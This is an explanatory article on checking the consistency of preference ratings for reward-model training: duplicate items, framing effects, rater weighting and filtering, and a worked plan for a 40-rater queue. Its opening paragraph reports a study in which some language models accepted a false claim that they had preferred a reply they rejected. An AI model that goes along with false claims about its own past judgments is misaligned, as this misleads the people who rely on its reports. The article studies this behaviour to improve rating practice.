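Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the need for these checks. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models, all released in 2025 or earlier, by telling them that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. When the models could see their earlier reasoning, nine accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Four models accepted it significantly more often when they could see only their earlier choice. For DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

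The experiment by Reiter and colleagues, published in September 2026, is a better guide to measuring a model's consistency. They ran each of their seven models three times on every task design and every tweet. These runs correspond to exact repeats, with the advantage that the model doesn't remember its previous answers. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs and 0.76 between different designs for the same model.

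Random variation between runs can't easily explain the drop, because Reiter and colleagues compared the designs using the label each model gave most often in its three runs, which removes much of that variation. The models mostly gave the same labels when a task was repeated, but their labels still depended on the design. A team that only repeated the same task would have missed this. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design.

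The models' confidence scores were no substitute for comparing designs. They matched the models' own repeated outputs better than they matched human labels. They also depended on the design. When a model labeled six tweets at once instead of one, its confidence in its offensive-language labels fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 points.

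The designs differed in features such as label order and the number of tweets per request, but not in wording, so the results don't show how the models would respond to reworded duplicates.

### Has anyone tested a live preference queue?

None of these studies put both exact repeats and independently checked reframed duplicates into a live queue of preference judgments. PRISM had some identical exchanges, and PluriHarms had some similar prompts, but neither had both kinds of duplicate. The bilingual hate speech experiment came closest because it included both exact and translated repeats, but its raters weren't judging model outputs, and it tested a change of language rather than wording.

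Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated and reworded items needed to check consistency, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They propose adding such items. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250. They estimate that a fuller check, which also tests for sensitivity to wording, would add 15% to 25% to the cost.

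## What should be done about an inconsistent pair?

Correcting only the flipped pairs would change very little. In the 40-rater queue, an estimated 19% of judgments depended on the wording. If the duplicates are typical of the queue, that is about 3,000 of the 16,000 original ratings, nearly all on items that were never repeated with new wording. The team therefore has to find what causes the flips, and the best clue is where they occur.

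| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats flip about as often as reframed duplicates | Ordinary inconsistency | More ratings per item, shorter sessions |
| One type of rewording produces most of the extra flips, mainly in one direction | The wording sways raters, or the two versions aren't equivalent | Check the equivalence again, then rewrite the question |
| Many raters flip on the same few items | Close calls, ambiguous items or faulty pairs | Read the items, then revise them or mark them as uncertain |
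| A few raters flip on many items | Haste or misreading | Collect more pairs from these raters and talk to them |
| Rewording adds flips in both directions | Each version makes different raters think of different things | Ask about specific qualities separately |

Flips also cluster by chance, so the team should compare their spread across raters and items with the spread expected if all raters and all items were equally prone to flips.

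Comparing raters' agreement with themselves and with one another can also help. When Abercrombie and colleagues sorted their 200 items this way, 14.5% looked like matters of opinion and 36.5% looked ambiguous or difficult. They couldn't confirm these interpretations, so the pattern is a reason to read an item but doesn't establish whether it is ambiguous, difficult or a matter of opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues match the remedy to the cause of the inconsistency. They would exclude or downweight answers that reflect no real preference, improve the question when raters form preferences on the spot, and fix the task when raters misunderstand it. This approach is sensible but hard to apply to a single pair, because the cause can rarely be identified from the scores alone.

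### Rewriting the question

If each wording draws attention to a different quality, the team can ask about each quality separately. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing "high quality" with "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". If the team still needs one overall rating, it can tell raters which quality matters most. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, since frequent use of it would suggest that the question is unclear.

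To rewrite the question, the team needs to know what it wants to measure, and it can't decide that from a low flip rate. The new question may also have a framing effect, so it needs its own duplicates. If the team combines ratings from before and after the change, replies may differ in score only because raters answered different questions about them.

Better training for raters may not be enough. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports an experiment on investment choices in which a random half of the participants got a short lesson on probability before choosing. Those who had the lesson averaged 5.6 inconsistencies and the others averaged 6.0, a difference that chance could easily explain.

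### Using both wordings

When neither wording is clearly better, the team can randomly assign half the raters to each and average the results. This takes little work beyond writing the second version. But averaging removes the bias only if the two wordings shift the results by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one raises the acceptance rate by 10 points and the other lowers it by 5, the average is still 2.5 points too high. If only one wording is faulty, half of its error remains. The team can measure the gap between the wordings but can't tell whether the unbiased answer lies between them, or where.

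Every item also needs the same mix of wordings. Suppose one wording lowers acceptance by 15 points. A reply judged by three raters under that wording and one under the other will score 7.5 points lower, on average, than an equally good reply with the opposite mix. But if all raters see the same wording and it lowers every score equally, the ranking of the replies stays the same, and a team that uses only the ranking may not need to do anything.

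Another option is to show each rater both descriptions. The evidence is better for combining them in one sentence, as in the experiment Kühberger describes, than for placing two versions side by side, where people tend to anchor on the first. The combined sentence should also be part of the stored prompt. If the user mentions only that an operation succeeds in 90 of 100 patients, and the team adds the 10 failures only for the rater, she judges a prompt that the reward model never receives.

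### Returning the pair to the rater

A team could also show raters their conflicting answers and let them decide. Economists have tested this with choices between investments and lotteries. People revise many of their conflicting choices, but it is harder to tell whether they have reconsidered or just want to look consistent.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The same options appeared in several forms, such as a gamble in two stages and a single gamble with the combined odds. The students then saw pairs of their own choices and said whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. They could change either choice, both or neither.

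The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs. To see how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it, the researchers also gave back pairs that already matched. Students revised only 1.9% of those. Over the two sessions, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

The students didn't fix every kind of conflict. One principle in the study was that a choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether the person has just turned down a safe alternative. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. If they had fixed other conflicts only to please the researchers, these should have become rarer too.

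But if students were discovering settled preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should have matched much better than their initial choices did. Agreement between sessions rose only from 68.1% for initial choices to 72.2% for final ones. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, but even among those with the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Some of the consistency students gained within a session had disappeared by the start of the next. When students explained their revisions, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. A team that returns pairs to its raters may therefore be changing their opinions as well as correcting their errors.

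Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested more directly for pressure. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A over C. About 85% accepted each sensible rule, and about 10% accepted its deliberately absurd opposite (here, C over A). Participants then chose between lotteries and saw where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. A shorter version with 500 people on Prolific tested one sensible rule and its opposite.

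| Rule that the choices broke | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rules, laboratory (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Sensible rule, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite rule, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than to fit its absurd opposite, which suggests reflection. Online, people changed their choices equally often for both rules. The online figures for the opposite rule come only from people who had accepted it, and many of them had probably misunderstood it. But any rating pool includes some confused people, and Prolific participants are closer to paid raters than students in a laboratory are.

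Online, people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Above-average scorers changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation, but it doesn't look like people who changed their choices were carefully correcting mistakes.

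One of their rules is that a person who faces the same choice again should choose the same option, which corresponds to an exact repeat. People changed their choices in 79% of the 52 conflicts with this rule, and nobody dropped the rule. For two rules about mixtures of lotteries, where the conflict is harder to see, people changed their choices only about a third of the time. Raters might likewise correct a plain slip more readily than a conflict between two descriptions.

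The comparison is uncertain, though. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the study and ran a 451-person replication focused on one rule. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, not including the rule about repeated choices. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of more demanding rules, but that doesn't explain the result for repeated choices, which involve the simplest rule. A more likely reason is that the original study had only seven conflicts with the opposite of that rule for comparison.

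*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching". Even without pressure, a revised choice may not be a corrected error. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of finding choices that people could improve, and found that they picked out different choices. The first looks for specific misconceptions, the second uses people's stated confidence, and the third checks whether the same behavior appears in a related problem where it is clearly a mistake.

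A rating team that returns pairs to raters should therefore include some that already match, and ask a neutral question that lets raters leave both answers unchanged. It should return only a few pairs. In a version of the laboratory experiment with more conflicts per person, people left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last. The team should store revised answers separately from the originals. The revised answers are most useful for comparing the wordings. If most raters settle on the answer they gave to the usual wording, that is some evidence for keeping that wording.

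### Reducing a rater's weight

In reward-model training, each rating contributes a penalty when the model predicts it badly, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying that penalty by a smaller weight when the rater or the item is inconsistent. How much smaller depends on what the inconsistency means. Suppose raters judge whether a reply is acceptable, each has a chance e of reporting the opposite of the right answer, and their errors are independent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater's vote is

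w = ln[(1 − e) / e]

A rater with a 10% error rate gets a weight of 2.20, and one with a 20% error rate gets 1.39. The second rater would change her answer on 32% of exact repeats, compared with 18% for the first, but her vote should still count 63% as much as the first rater's. Only a rater who answers at random should get a weight of zero.

This calculation assumes that the team knows each rater's error rate, and 10 pairs per rater are far too few to estimate it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. But if raters differ as little as those in the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, only about 8% of the variation in scores based on 20 items would reflect real differences between raters. Reweighting also doesn't correct a bias that all raters share, so if a question makes everyone too lenient, the weighted average will be too lenient.

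### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms harm ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.19 points higher on the 100-point scale than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

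The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, although the abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. If everyone rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. The 18.6% should also be compared with the result of removing the same number of raters at random, because removing any raters from a small panel can change its majority.

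Raters who change their verdict with the wording used the scale differently from those who don't, so removing them changes whose views the developer counts. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give the same verdict under both wordings, and 45 of those 60 call a prompt harmful. The other 40 change with the wording. If the developer drops them, the share who call the prompt harmful is 75%. This is right for the whole group only if the other 40 would, on reflection, divide in the same way. If 10 of them would call the prompt harmful, the true share is 55%. If none would, it is 45%, and the majority verdict is reversed.

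Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study this problem for economic choices such as enrollment in pension plans. Under plausible assumptions, researchers can at least partly identify what consistent people prefer. To extend the result to everyone, they need to know how preferences relate to sensitivity to framing. The harm ratings give reason to worry that the two are closely related.

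Part of that relationship may come from the measure of inconsistency, which depends on how much a rater's scores vary within a topic. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will show little variation, while one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may look inconsistent. In that case, the filter is more likely to keep harsh raters, whether or not they are more reliable.

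Checking the demographics of the remaining raters won't reveal this shift in the average harm rating, because raters' traits barely predicted their inconsistency. Attention checks aren't enough either, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among people who passed them. They leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model. Until someone tests this, a team should compare them itself on held-out ratings before discarding anyone's work.

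Removing items has a similar drawback. Ghafouri and colleagues sensibly suggest leaving out greetings and other exchanges where there is little to judge. But raters may also flip on items that involve real conflicts of values, and removing those leaves less data for training the reward model on the questions people find difficult.

### Keeping the conflict

The team can also keep both answers. If a rater picks A under one wording and B under the other, each answer can enter training with half weight. In the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with only these two answers would have equal scores for A and B. Equal scores are reasonable if the conflict is random error. With a 10% error rate and no prior reason to favor either answer, two conflicting answers give no information about which one is right, while two matching answers are both wrong only about 1% of the time.

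Ghafouri and colleagues suggest going further and making the reward model less certain about inconsistent items, so that the language model is rewarded less for a high but doubtful score. This requires a reward model that can represent uncertainty, and most output only a single number. The added uncertainty could also be misleading if raters' answers conflict because they misread the question. For example, a confusing question about whether a recipe is poisonous could produce conflicting answers even when the recipe's safety isn't in doubt. A team should fix obvious misunderstandings before it records the remaining conflicts as uncertainty.

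### Why shouldn't consistency affect pay?

Basing bonuses or dismissals on a consistency score rewards raters for remembering their earlier answers. Suppose a rater would flip on 30% of reframed duplicates if she judged every item afresh. If she starts keeping notes and copies half of her second answers from them, her flip rate falls to 15%, but her first answers, which make up nearly all of the training data, are no better than before.

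Dismissing the raters with the most flips has the same effect more slowly. Those who remain will include people who were lucky, always choose the middle of the scale or are good at spotting duplicates. The flip rate will fall, and the project will seem to have improved. If first-response analysis shows that the gap between first answers to the two wordings has stayed the same, raters are probably recognizing items, and the wording still affects them.

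Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a qualitative review before excluding anyone, as well as realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalize careful thought. If the review shows, for example, that a rater misread the direction of a reversed scale, the team should correct the scale. If the team has to judge individual raters, questions with known answers are a better basis than inconsistent pairs because copying an earlier wrong answer doesn't help the rater.

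### A decision for the 40-rater queue

Rewording raised the flip rate by 12 points, mostly toward rejecting replies. If it had added few flips, the designer would have left the wording alone and collected more ratings per item, but now she looks for the type of rewording responsible. Suppose half of the 100 items were repeated with a different question and half with a reworded prompt.

| What changed | Flips on reframed duplicates | Flips on exact repeats | Predicted and opposite flips |
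|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 80 of 200 (40%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 68 and 12 |
| Prompt | 40 of 200 (20%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 22 and 18 |

The question's wording accounts for nearly all of the effect. Suppose the usual version was "Is this reply acceptable?", the new one was "Is this reply unacceptable?", and raters answered yes or no. Then the 68 predicted flips are cases where a rater said yes to both. Some raters may tend to say yes, or they may look for faults when they read the word "unacceptable".

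Before changing anything, she checks the raters and the items. If the raters' flip counts have a standard deviation of about 1.4, as they would if all raters were equally likely to flip, she takes no action against individuals. She rereads the items that flipped in at least three of their four pairs, but rewrites them only if she finds a fault, since about eight items would flip that often by chance.

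She then replaces yes and no with two buttons labeled "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and tests them on new raters. Half see the buttons under the old question and half under the new one. With 200 independent ratings for each question, the 95% interval on the difference is about 10 points either way, narrow enough to tell whether most of the original 28-point net shift has gone. The test adds 400 ratings, or 2.5% of the original work. If the shift disappears, the habit of saying yes was probably the cause, and she keeps the buttons. If it remains, she asks about specific faults instead, or uses each question for half the ratings and averages the answers.

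The original 16,000 ratings all used the old yes-or-no question, so she has new raters judge a random sample of the replies using whichever version she chose. She keeps the old ratings if few majority verdicts change, and collects new ones for the whole set if many do. She leaves the 120 flipped pairs in the data with each answer at half weight, and puts fresh duplicates in the next queue to check whether the new version also has framing effects.
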